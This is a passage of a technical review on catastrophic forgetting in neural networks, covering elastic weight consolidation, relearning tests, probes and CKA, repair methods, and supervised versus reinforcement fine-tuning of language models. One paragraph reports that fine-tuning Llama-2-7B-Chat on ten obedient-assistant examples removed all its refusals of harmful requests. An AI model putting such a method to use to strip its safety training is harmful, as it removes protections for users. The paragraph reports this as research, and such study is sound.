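EWC keeps one importance value per weight and ignores interactions between weights. This keeps the method practical, since a full Hessian for a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries, but it can also cause the method to fail. Suppose the order of the two tasks is reversed, so the network first learns the task at 45 degrees. The loss on that task depends only on the sum of the weights, so increasing one and decreasing the other by the same amount would not change it. EWC gives the two weights equal importance but does not record that their changes can cancel. When the network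 then trains on the input (1, 0), $w_2$ stays at zero and the network never reaches the solution that fits both tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on long sequences of shuffled-digit tasks and found that the error rate grew only modestly as tasks were added. Similar tasks used mostly the same weights throughout the network, while dissimilar tasks used different weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title and also found much less forgetting, along with slightly slower learning of new tasks.

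In the harder test, a single network learned ten Atari games, returning to each several times. Each game counted for at most 1 point, which meant human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. With EWC, the network learned to play many of the games, though it did not match ten separate networks. Both versions also had a short-term memory and a few reserved weights for each game, so the performance with EWC was not due to EWC alone.

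To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly. Noise confined to weights that EWC rated as completely unimportant did as much damage as the noise that mostly spared the important ones. It should have done none, so EWC had underestimated how much some weights mattered.

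In recent large models, EWC has often protected old abilities but hindered the learning of new ones. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), it reduced forgetting only by severely limiting what the model learned about a new subject. Choosing the new training data carefully led to less forgetting and more learning. *RECALL* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. In one run with a strong penalty and a low learning rate, success on old tasks rose from 87.6% to 90.8%, but success on the new tasks stayed at 32.0%. Across a range of penalty strengths, EWC did not match the overall success of replay.

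Estimating which weights matter is also difficult in large models, because the original training data may be unavailable or too varied to sample well. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) estimates importance from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many academic subjects. This estimate may give little protection to abilities that the questions don't test.

EWC seems more useful as an addition to other methods. In *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026), adding an EWC-style penalty to replay raised the success rate on a sequence of simulated robot tasks, with both small and large amounts of replay. Watts and colleagues got a better trade-off between learning and forgetting from EWC after sharpness-aware pretraining had reduced the curvature.

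## Relearning and recovery tests: whether forgotten knowledge is gone

A network that fails its source task after fine-tuning may still relearn it quickly. Training on the target task can also make the source task faster to learn, so quick relearning is evidence of surviving source training only if the network relearns faster than a control network trained only on the target task. Suppose a network with random weights takes 10,000 steps to learn the source task, a network trained only on the target task takes 4,000, and the fine-tuned network takes 3,000. The fine-tuned network needs 70% fewer steps than the random network, but only its 25% saving over the target-only network is evidence that source training survived.

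If the source task consists of unrelated facts, an experimenter can check what survived without measuring how fast the network relearns, by retraining it on some of the facts and testing it on the others. Retraining cannot teach the network the facts it leaves out, so any of those the network recovers must have survived in the weights.

### Old associations that return together

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a network on 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings until it had learned them perfectly. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on some of the original 100. Early in retraining, its errors on the pairs they left out fell almost as much as its errors on the pairs they included, even when they included only 10.

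Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that many shared weights store each pair. Learning the new pairs moves these weights away from their old values, and retraining on any old pair moves them part of the way back. For example, suppose a model with two weights gives the right outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), and later training adds 0.5 to both weights. The outputs are then too high by 0.5 and 1. Retraining on the first input alone lowers the first weight by 0.5, which also halves the error on the second input.

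The correction can also hurt. If later training had added 0.5 to $w_1$ and subtracted 0.8 from $w_2$, the output for the second input would be 0.3 too low. Lowering $w_1$ by 0.5 would then make it 0.8 too low. But Hinton and Plaut show that when the damage is in a random direction, the correction helps more often than it hurts. For these two inputs, the first small step of retraining helps for three quarters of all damage directions.

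They also calculated the size of the effect for a network without hidden units whose inputs are random zeros and ones. Retraining on one old pair initially improves another by about a quarter as much as retraining on that other pair directly, and the contributions of different pairs add up. With 50 pairs retrained, the improvement in a pair left out, as a fraction of the improvement in a retrained pair, is

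$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{1 + 49 \times 0.25} \approx 0.94$$

With 10 pairs retrained, the same formula gives 0.77. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues. The calculation also assumes random damage, whereas Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to change weights in the directions that hurt the old task most. Five new pairs are also a mild disturbance to a network that has learned 100.

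Hetherington and Seidenberg measured savings in their copy of McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. After training it on the ones problems and then the twos, they trained it on a mixture of ones and threes. The threes, which were new to the network, served as a control. The network did about equally well on both sets in the first five passes, but it made significantly fewer errors on the ones over the first 25. Another network trained on both sets from the start learned them equally easily, so the difference came from the earlier training.

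When Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained the network on the ones alone, its score rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and 97.5% in five. This may be weaker evidence of survival than it appears, because they give no score for a control network after three or five passes. The ones had no clear advantage that early in the mixed training, so the network may have recovered quickly partly because it could learn any addition problem quickly.

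Savings nevertheless became a common measure. According to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, all the authors at the 1993 workshop used them.

### Training a capability away and back

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed a capability from a language model without knowing exactly what the model could do before. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore chose the capabilities of the models they studied, which were small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar.

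In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a network on several counting and indexing tasks, including counting the letters a, b and c in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, b appeared exactly once more than a, so the network could find the answer by counting a and adding one. They call an old capability "weakly relevant" if it works on the fine-tuning examples only because of such a shortcut, and "strongly relevant" if it helps with the new task in general. They varied the relevance by changing the share of counting examples before fine-tuning that involved counting b, from 0.1% to 30%.

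When b had been rare, the network's accuracy at counting a collapsed soon after fine-tuning began, especially if the shortcut was common. After 10,000 iterations of fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues retrained the network to count a. The control had been trained to count b and was learning to count a for the first time.

| Network | Iterations until it counted a well | Savings compared with the control |
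|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, strongly relevant capability | 100 to 1,000 | 78% to 98% |
| Fine-tuned, weakly relevant capability | about 3,000 | about 33% |
| Control | 4,500 | – |

The control reached perfect accuracy only at the larger of two learning rates, while the fine-tuned networks recovered even at the smaller one. The savings in the table for the smaller rate may therefore be too low.

Jain and colleagues also searched the fine-tuned networks for the units whose removal would most improve counting a. After fine-tuning at the smaller learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 units restored this ability and made the network worse at counting b. A simple probe could read the number of a's from the network's layers about as well as before fine-tuning, except when the larger learning rate had been combined with a weakly relevant capability.

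They conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a capability itself and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that converts its output into the new answer. However, the experiment is well suited to finding wrappers. When the shortcut is available, the new answer depends on the count of a, so fine-tuning reinforces the counting. In the network built with Tracr, the attention pattern, which shows which letters a transformer draws on, stayed fixed on a after most fine-tuning. It changed only when there was no shortcut and the learning rate was larger. The results are good evidence that a capability survives when the new task uses it, but weaker evidence about capabilities the new task doesn't use.

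Jain and colleagues also tested language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control model had not been trained on any stories with twists. After one fine-tuning method, 12% of the models' stories had twists at either learning rate, the same share as in the control, so these models can be compared fairly with it.

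| Iterations of retraining | Fine-tuned, larger learning rate | Fine-tuned, smaller learning rate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models had a head start that was gone by 3,000 iterations. The percentages are all close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories, so the smaller differences could be chance. The training loss is firmer evidence. The fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level the control never reached.

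### Facts that return without retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, applied the logic of Hinton and Plaut's test on a much larger scale. They trained a language model on invented biographies of about 100,000 people, with six facts per person, such as a birthday and an employer, and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

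They saved copies of the model throughout fine-tuning. They then retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old question data and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of fine-tuning scored 96%. Nothing about one invented person reveals another's birthday, so a model that had lost these facts would have scored close to zero. (The figures for the fall count only the first token of each answer, a word or part of a word, whereas the recovery figures require the whole answer. The recovery test is therefore the stricter one.)

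Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They think the model kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The first 150 steps of fine-tuning changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training, which they interpret as undoing that training. Freezing the lowest layers during fine-tuning raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Replaying half the old data raised it to 81%.

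They make the same argument about safety training, with weaker evidence. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chatbot model, refused every harmful request in a test. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient assistant, it refused none. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. But the experiment had no control, and a model that never had safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples, because refusing is a simple behavior.

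Changing the prompt can sometimes restore capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed, as in a 2024 study by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan, cited by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. The 2024 study's explanation is that a language model has to infer from the prompt which task to do, and fine-tuning can change what it infers. If the new prompt does not contain the answer, this recovery is strong evidence that the capability survived fine-tuning, because changing the prompt does not change the weights.

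Palit and colleagues found that old facts can return even while fine-tuning continues on new facts alone. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented people, A and B, and split the possible answers, such as cities, into a separate group for each set. They then fine-tuned it only on new people whose answers all came from B's group. Recall of A collapsed long before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined.

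The collapse happened because all the new answers came from one group. Early in fine-tuning, the model can reduce its errors by shifting its internal states toward that group. Questions about old and new people have a similar form, so the states for A shift too. The model also normalizes each state, rescaling it to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. If that part has length 1 and a shift at right angles to it has length 3, normalization reduces the part to $1/\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or 32%, of the total length.

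Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift starts to obscure them as well. Further training then reduces the shift, and many facts in A become readable again. To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the model's output scores on A and subtracted it from every answer. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The timing also fits the explanation. When they varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the number of training steps before the low point varied by a factor of three, but the low point always came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts.

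Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, describe another recovery during training on other material. They repeatedly fine-tuned language models on a series of documents in a fixed order. The models forgot each document while training on the others but began to recover it before seeing it again. The effect was more robust in larger models. The models had already been through the whole cycle, including the documents just before the forgotten one, so this is weak evidence about a single switch from a source task to a target task, where there is no cycle to learn.

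### Repairs that use the original model

Restoring the original weights reverses all the forgetting, but it also discards the new task. Repair methods try to recover the old abilities without losing the new one. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) use only the weights from before and after fine-tuning, with no examples or training. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, then split the resulting update for each weight matrix into components of different strengths. They keep the strong components, which they think carry the new task, and delete the weak ones, which they treat as noise from training.

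Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each and tested the results on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least 3 percentage points and raised 55 by at least 3 points. The repair recovered an average of 80.9% of each loss, while keeping 73.1% of the gains on other benchmarks and 97.3% of the performance on the new tasks. In the worst case, fine-tuning on medical questions cut Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair reversed about 88% of that drop.

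These results are weak evidence of what the fine-tuned weights retained. Deleting a component of the update restores the original weights in that direction, so the recovered ability may come from the original model. Restoring all the original weights would count as 100% recovery. A weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76.3% of each loss, nearly as much as Abro and Tahir's method, and reversed more of the GSM8K drop. Their method was clearly better only at keeping the gains on other benchmarks, of which the weighted average kept 55.8%.

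Palit and colleagues did the opposite with OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. They deleted only the strongest component of each update. This restored most of the old facts that fine-tuning had hidden, whereas subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. Their edit also requires the original weights, but it takes very little information from them. About 4,000 numbers describe one component of a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, which contains 4 million weights. Most of what the edited model used to recall the facts must therefore have been in the fine-tuned weights, which makes this much better evidence of retention.

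The two studies seem to disagree about whether the damage lies in the strong components or the weak ones, but they measured different things. Palit and colleagues tracked recall of single facts while the model learned a narrow set of new answers, whereas Abro and Tahir tested broad abilities after fine-tuning on whole tasks. The strongest component may also carry both the damage and the new task, since deleting it made OLMo worse at the new facts.

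*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network. This network reads the model's internal states and corrects the last one before the output, mainly when a prompt is unrelated to the new task. A second network generates the side network from the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on 150 general prompts. It was trained on examples from nine other fine-tuned models, whose side networks had been trained on general questions with their correct answers.

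The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks, up from about 82% before the repair. The repair recovered about 78% of the lost points for Qwen2.5-7B and about half for Llama-3.1-8B. Results varied widely between benchmarks. One repaired Qwen model scored 70.4 on a benchmark where the original scored 51.4, so the repair must have added some ability as well as recovering it. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the Llama models fell from 19.9 to zero and recovered only to between 8 and 11.

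The side network is about 0.13% of the size of the model, so it probably relies heavily on what the fine-tuned model still computes. Tang and colleagues did not attach the same kind of side network to a model that never had the abilities, which would have shown how much the side network contributes by itself. They also fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small addition to them, so removing the addition would have restored the original model exactly.

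### Knowledge that later training overwrites

Old knowledge can survive fine-tuning even when a recovery test fails to restore it. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on new facts in two separate runs, one giving invented people random employers, cities and languages, and the other teaching the manufacturers of real products. Recall of the old facts collapsed in both runs. It recovered as training on the invented people continued, but in the product run it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Deleting the strongest component of each update brought most of the old facts back, so the continued decline in the product run did not show that they had been overwritten.

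Palit and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much a question reveals about its answer. The name of a car model suggests a carmaker, so a shift that all the new facts share keeps helping with the products, and training does not push the model to reverse it. They studied only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts differed in other ways too.

Some of the loss could not be recovered by any method the researchers tried. In the small transformer, A kept declining slowly after they subtracted the common shift. They attribute this to each new fact moving the internal state of similar old facts slightly toward the new answer. These changes differ from fact to fact, so no single correction can reverse them, and they accumulate as fine-tuning continues. When the new people's answers came from both groups, A and B declined steadily, with no sudden collapse and no recovery.

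The 96% in Zheng and colleagues' recovery test fits this account, since the same test gave nearly 100% early in fine-tuning. After 150 steps, the model had lost access to most of the old facts, but the few that retraining could not recover were lost later, while the model was learning about the new people.

The size of the immediate drop can therefore be a poor measure of permanent loss. Palit and colleagues also reproduced the collapse in a much simpler two-layer memory model. In that model, the common shift did little harm to B because it favored the group that B's answers came from. But the new facts used the same answers as B, and learning them gradually changed the weights B depended on. Subtracting the shift restored A but barely helped B.

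## Measurements inside the network: what changes and what stays

Relearning tests and repairs alter a network to find out what it has kept. Researchers can also examine the fine-tuned network's activations on source-task inputs without changing the network. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations, measures how well the source-task answers can be predicted from them. A similarity score measures how much the layer's activations changed during fine-tuning.

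### What each instrument can miss

The usual similarity score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). The experimenter feeds the same inputs to both versions of the network and records one layer's activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After shifting every column so that it averages zero, the score is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

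where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Identical activations score 1. So do activations that differ only because the units have swapped places or all grown by the same factor.

Other harmless changes can lower the score considerably. Suppose ten units vary independently and equally strongly, and fine-tuning multiplies one unit's activity by ten. CKA falls to 0.34, although a linear probe could simply divide that unit's activity by ten. CKA can also stay high after a harmful change. If one unit varies ten times as much as another and fine-tuning silences the weaker one, CKA stays above 0.999, even if only the weaker unit carried the source-task answer. Nor does CKA show whether a change helped or hurt the source task. In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas blame reliance on a single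 similarity score for conflicting findings about fine-tuning.

Probes come closer to measuring how much of the earlier task survives. But they are trained on source-task data, and they may test a language model on an easier task than the original. The probe in *LUMOS* (2026), for example, receives a question and an answer and predicts from the model's activations whether the answer is right. A model could pass this test and still be unable to produce the answer.

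### Probes find much less forgetting

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues) compared the two ways of scoring a source task after ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10 is similar to CIFAR-100 but has 10 classes.

| Source task, then later training | Accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after | Probe accuracy after |
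|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-10, then the other half | about 85% | 63.6% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet, then bird species | 71.6% | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet, then indoor scenes | 71.6% | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| First tenth of CIFAR-100, then nine more tasks | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |

In the longest sequence, the network's accuracy fell 61 points when measured at its output layer, but only about 17 points when measured with the probe. A network four times as wide did no better at the output layer (21.2%), but its probe accuracy was higher, at 70.5%, so measuring only the output layer would have missed the benefit of size.

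Replay helped the output layer more than the layers below it. When Davari and colleagues replayed 5 stored images per class, ordinary accuracy on the first task rose from 20.8% to 52.1% and probe accuracy rose from 64.8% to 74.2%. Replaying 20 images per class instead of 5 added another 9 points to ordinary accuracy but only 2 to probe accuracy. This fits a 2026 analysis, cited in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, that suggests a little replay protects the internal representation but the output layer needs more.

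It is less clear how much of the probe accuracy is memory of the source task, because the study had no control network trained only on the later tasks. In an online version of the ten-task sequence, where the network sees each example once, the network scored 18.6% on the first task just after learning it and 12.2% at the end. The probe then scored 39.8%, over twice what the network had ever achieved. At least part of that accuracy must come from features learned on later tasks or from the probe's own training.

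*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of deliberate forgetting, gives an idea of how high a probe's baseline accuracy can be. A linear probe recognised 45.1% of the images in one CIFAR-10 class from the activations of a network retrained without that class, compared with about 10% for guessing.

### Where in the network the loss occurs

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA to find the layers that change most. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained three types of image network on one task and then the other, with a separate output layer for each task. The next table combines their CKA scores for the ResNet with the probe accuracies that Davari and colleagues measured when they reproduced the experiment. Block 0 is nearest the input.

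| Block | CKA, before and after the second task | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 0.93 | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% |

CKA and the probe both place the damage near the output, but they give different estimates of its size. In block 4, CKA found very little similarity between the representations before and after fine-tuning, while the probe's accuracy fell by one point.

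Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether the changes in the upper layers caused the forgetting, which similarity scores alone cannot establish. They first froze the lowest layers during training on the second task. This hardly affected how well the network learned the task, so evidently those layers had needed little change. In a separate test, they took the fully fine-tuned network and reset some of its layers to their weights from before the second task. Resetting the highest layers raised accuracy on the first task significantly, while resetting the same number of the lowest layers raised it much less. Since a reset involves no training on first-task data, the fine-tuned lower layers must still have produced activations that the old upper layers could use.

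In a DenseNet, fine-tuning on the second task reduced accuracy on the first from 86.9% to 47.5%. A linear classifier trained on activations from the whole fine-tuned network raised it to 80.2%. The same method reached only 44.7% on an untrained network, so a large set of activations is not enough by itself. However, the network may have learned features from the second task that also help with the first.

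Training on the second task seems to improve some features. A ResNet trained for 90 passes on the first task, 90 on the second and 90 more on the first did better on the first task than one trained on it for all 270 passes.

A large change in the upper layers does not always cause forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues built a model in which the two tasks used non-overlapping features. Its final-layer weights changed greatly during training on the second task, but its answers on the first task stayed the same. In ordinary networks, replay and elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting by keeping the upper layers more stable.

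### Similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish

Two of their experiments at first seemed to conflict on whether a network forgets more when the next task is similar. A network trained to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when the next task was also about objects than when it was about animals. But a network trained on four classes, two animals and two objects, forgot more about the animals when the next task was about animals.

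Ramasesh and colleagues explain this by what the first task required the network to learn. Training only on objects does not require a network to represent animals differently, so it represents both possible second tasks as fairly similar to the first, and the less similar one causes more forgetting. The four-class network has learned to separate animals from objects, so further training on one group causes little forgetting of the other. To test this explanation, they gave a two-class network a third category, "other", containing assorted images. This made the network represent unfamiliar images differently and reduced forgetting.

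They then blended images and labels from the old task with those of a dissimilar new task in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst for intermediate blends, as it was for intermediate angles in the linear models. But when the new task consists mostly of old data, the low forgetting is partly due to replay.

### Which invariances survive

A layer is invariant to a change in the input, such as a shift in lighting, if its activations stay the same. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, tested whether such invariances survive fine-tuning. For each image, they made a second one that produced nearly the same activations in a given layer of the pretrained network. They then fed both sets of images to the fine-tuned network and used CKA to check whether that layer's activations were still similar.

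The networks were 12-layer transformers pretrained on ImageNet. After they were fine-tuned to classify CIFAR-10 images, ordinary CKA showed almost no change in the earliest layers. But the new test showed a moderate loss of invariance there, the smallest loss around layer 5, and the largest near the output. Merlin and colleagues think the early layers were adapting to the new kind of image. The constructed images may exaggerate the loss, since they were made to match in one particular network and need not resemble its usual inputs.

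Some invariances moved to earlier layers instead of disappearing. Those of layers 6 to 12 in the pretrained network more closely matched those of layers 4 to 8 in the fine-tuned network. This shift may free the later layers for the new task. Comparing each layer only with the same layer before fine-tuning would make the shift look like forgetting. These comparisons don't measure how well the network still classifies ImageNet photographs.

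### Change and importance in language models

Language models also change most near the output. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). The amount of change also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor* (2025), reinforcement learning left activations on unrelated text close to those of the original model (0.94 on a variant of CKA), while supervised fine-tuning moved them further for similar performance on the new task.

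Li and colleagues also estimated which parts of a model mattered for each task, by replacing activations with those from an input stripped of the relevant information. The layers that mattered most were often not the ones that had changed most. Overlap between the parts important to each task predicted forgetting better. Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, fine-tuning on one task tended to hurt the other more when they shared more of these parts. Freezing the shared parts during fine-tuning recovered some of the lost performance, so the overlap was at least partly a cause.

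### Information that is present and information in use

The main objection to probes is that each one learns a new readout, so high accuracy shows only that the information is present, not that the network can use it. For example, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) recovered supposedly deleted answers from the hidden layers of language models, but only after training a new decoder on some of those answers.

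The old output layer sometimes needs very little repair. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) examined image classifiers fine-tuned on only some of the classes they knew. The networks then tended to misclassify images from the absent classes as fine-tuned ones, but adding the same constant to the scores of all absent classes recovered much of the lost accuracy. For example, if a photograph of a cat scores 4 for "cat", 1 for "fox" and 5 for the fine-tuned class "truck", adding 2 to both animal scores makes "cat" the highest. This leaves the gap between "cat" and "fox" unchanged, so the network and its old output layer must still have been distinguishing the two animals before the correction.

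Old knowledge can also affect a network's answers without any repair, sometimes for the worse. *What Happens to the Source Domain in Transfer Learning?* (Alnouri and Alsallakh, 2023) tested how well a fine-tuned image classifier still recognises its source classes, and found that the retained knowledge can interfere with learning and recognising the new ones. The follow-up, *Detrimental Memories in Transfer Learning*, reports that particular memories of the source data can disrupt the model's predictions on certain inputs. If old knowledge causes errors, the network is still using it, whatever a probe finds. That knowledge may be far from complete, however, since *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* reports a significant fall in the recognition of concepts outside the target task.

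Better evidence would come from a test that the network can pass only by using the old knowledge, through its own output layer and with no retraining. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) devised one in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels, in which each symbol could expand in, for instance, six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the models on strings that used only three of the six. The deleted expansions soon fell from half of the model's output to nearly zero.

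However, the model could still use the deleted expansions as context. When the earlier part of a string used deleted expansions and the correct continuation used permitted ones, the model's predictions stayed close to the best possible for a long time. Fine-tuning could not have taught it this, because the grammar had assigned the expansions at random and the deleted ones never appeared in the new data. These predictions got worse only after orders of magnitude more training, at about the time the model's activations began to differ between deleted and permitted expansions.

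The two stages seem to have different causes. The optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but if their directions are random it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. At a tenth of the learning rate, a steady change should therefore take 10 times as many steps and a random drift 100 times as many. In tests at three learning rates, the old output disappeared at the rate expected from steady change, and the internal representation at the rate expected from random drift. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could preserve the internal representation without delaying the disappearance of the old output.

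Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a transformer pretrained on mixed English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps. Until about step 100, though, it could still use French context to predict English text, and it recovered its French immediately when French returned to the training data. After that, it relearned French much more slowly. A hundred steps is not many, so an ordinary fine-tuning run might well reach this second stage, although the timing depends on the model and the learning rate.

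The fine-tuning data in these experiments covered only part of what the model already knew. In two larger code-writing models fine-tuned to prefer certain formatting, the separation between the stages appeared only in some cases.

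## Controlled fine-tuning experiments on language models

A pretrained language model's earlier training covers many abilities, from arithmetic to refusing dangerous requests, rather than a single source task. Experimenters therefore fine-tune the model on one target task and retest it on a range of benchmarks. To find out what causes forgetting, they fine-tune several copies of the same model and change one factor at a time, such as the source of the example answers or the learning rate.

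Besides MMLU and MATH, these experiments often use IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Other common choices are three multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense and TruthfulQA for factual accuracy.

### Three ways to train on a target task

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. For a question $x$ and an example answer $y^*$, the loss is

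$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's next token after reading the question and the example up to that point. Each step raises these probabilities. The examples usually come from people or from another model, so they may be unlike anything the model would write itself. Researchers call such training off-policy.

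Reinforcement learning (RL) is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers. In GRPO, the algorithm most of these studies use, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. For example, if two of five answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.4. The right answers then get a weight of +0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4, before rescaling.

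Self-distillation is for tasks that have example answers but no scoring program. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as student and teacher:

1. The student reads only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the question together with an expert's answer. It then goes through the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point.
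3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training. The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On a test of tool use, which requires choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs, the base model solved 42% of the problems without the expert's answer in its prompt and 100% with it.

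### On-policy training and forgetting

*RL's Razor* compared SFT with GRPO, an RL method, by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to find the best trade-off each method could reach, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. With RL, scores on six other benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the target task rose. With SFT, they fell, most steeply in the mathematics experiment, where even small gains in accuracy came with large drops in the other scores. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference between SFT and RL when the researchers retested it on opening and closing drawers.

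Their explanation is that RL changes the model's behavior less. They measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability.

Many questions have several acceptable answers. Suppose a model gives 30% to correct answer A, 10% to correct answer B and 60% to wrong answers. If RL rewards any correct answer, the always-correct model nearest the original gives 75% to A and 25% to B, which keeps their ratio. SFT on examples that all contain B pushes the model toward 100% for B. Both solutions are always right, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.92 for the RL solution and 2.30 for the SFT solution. *RL's Razor* includes a proof that RL reaches the nearest correct solution, but only for a restricted class of models that does not include neural networks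 in general.

The researchers ran a more thorough test on a small image classifier. They trained it to recognise both clothing and digits, then to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. A curve based on the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, for both SFT and RL. The size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

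The researchers worked out which labels would solve the digit task with the smallest possible divergence from the original model. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL. Off-policy training therefore does not have to cause more forgetting, provided the examples stay close to what the model already does.

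*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in models with up to 8 billion weights. The target tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown arithmetic puzzles. The SFT examples were correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

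| Target task and model | SFT: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| IFEval, Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
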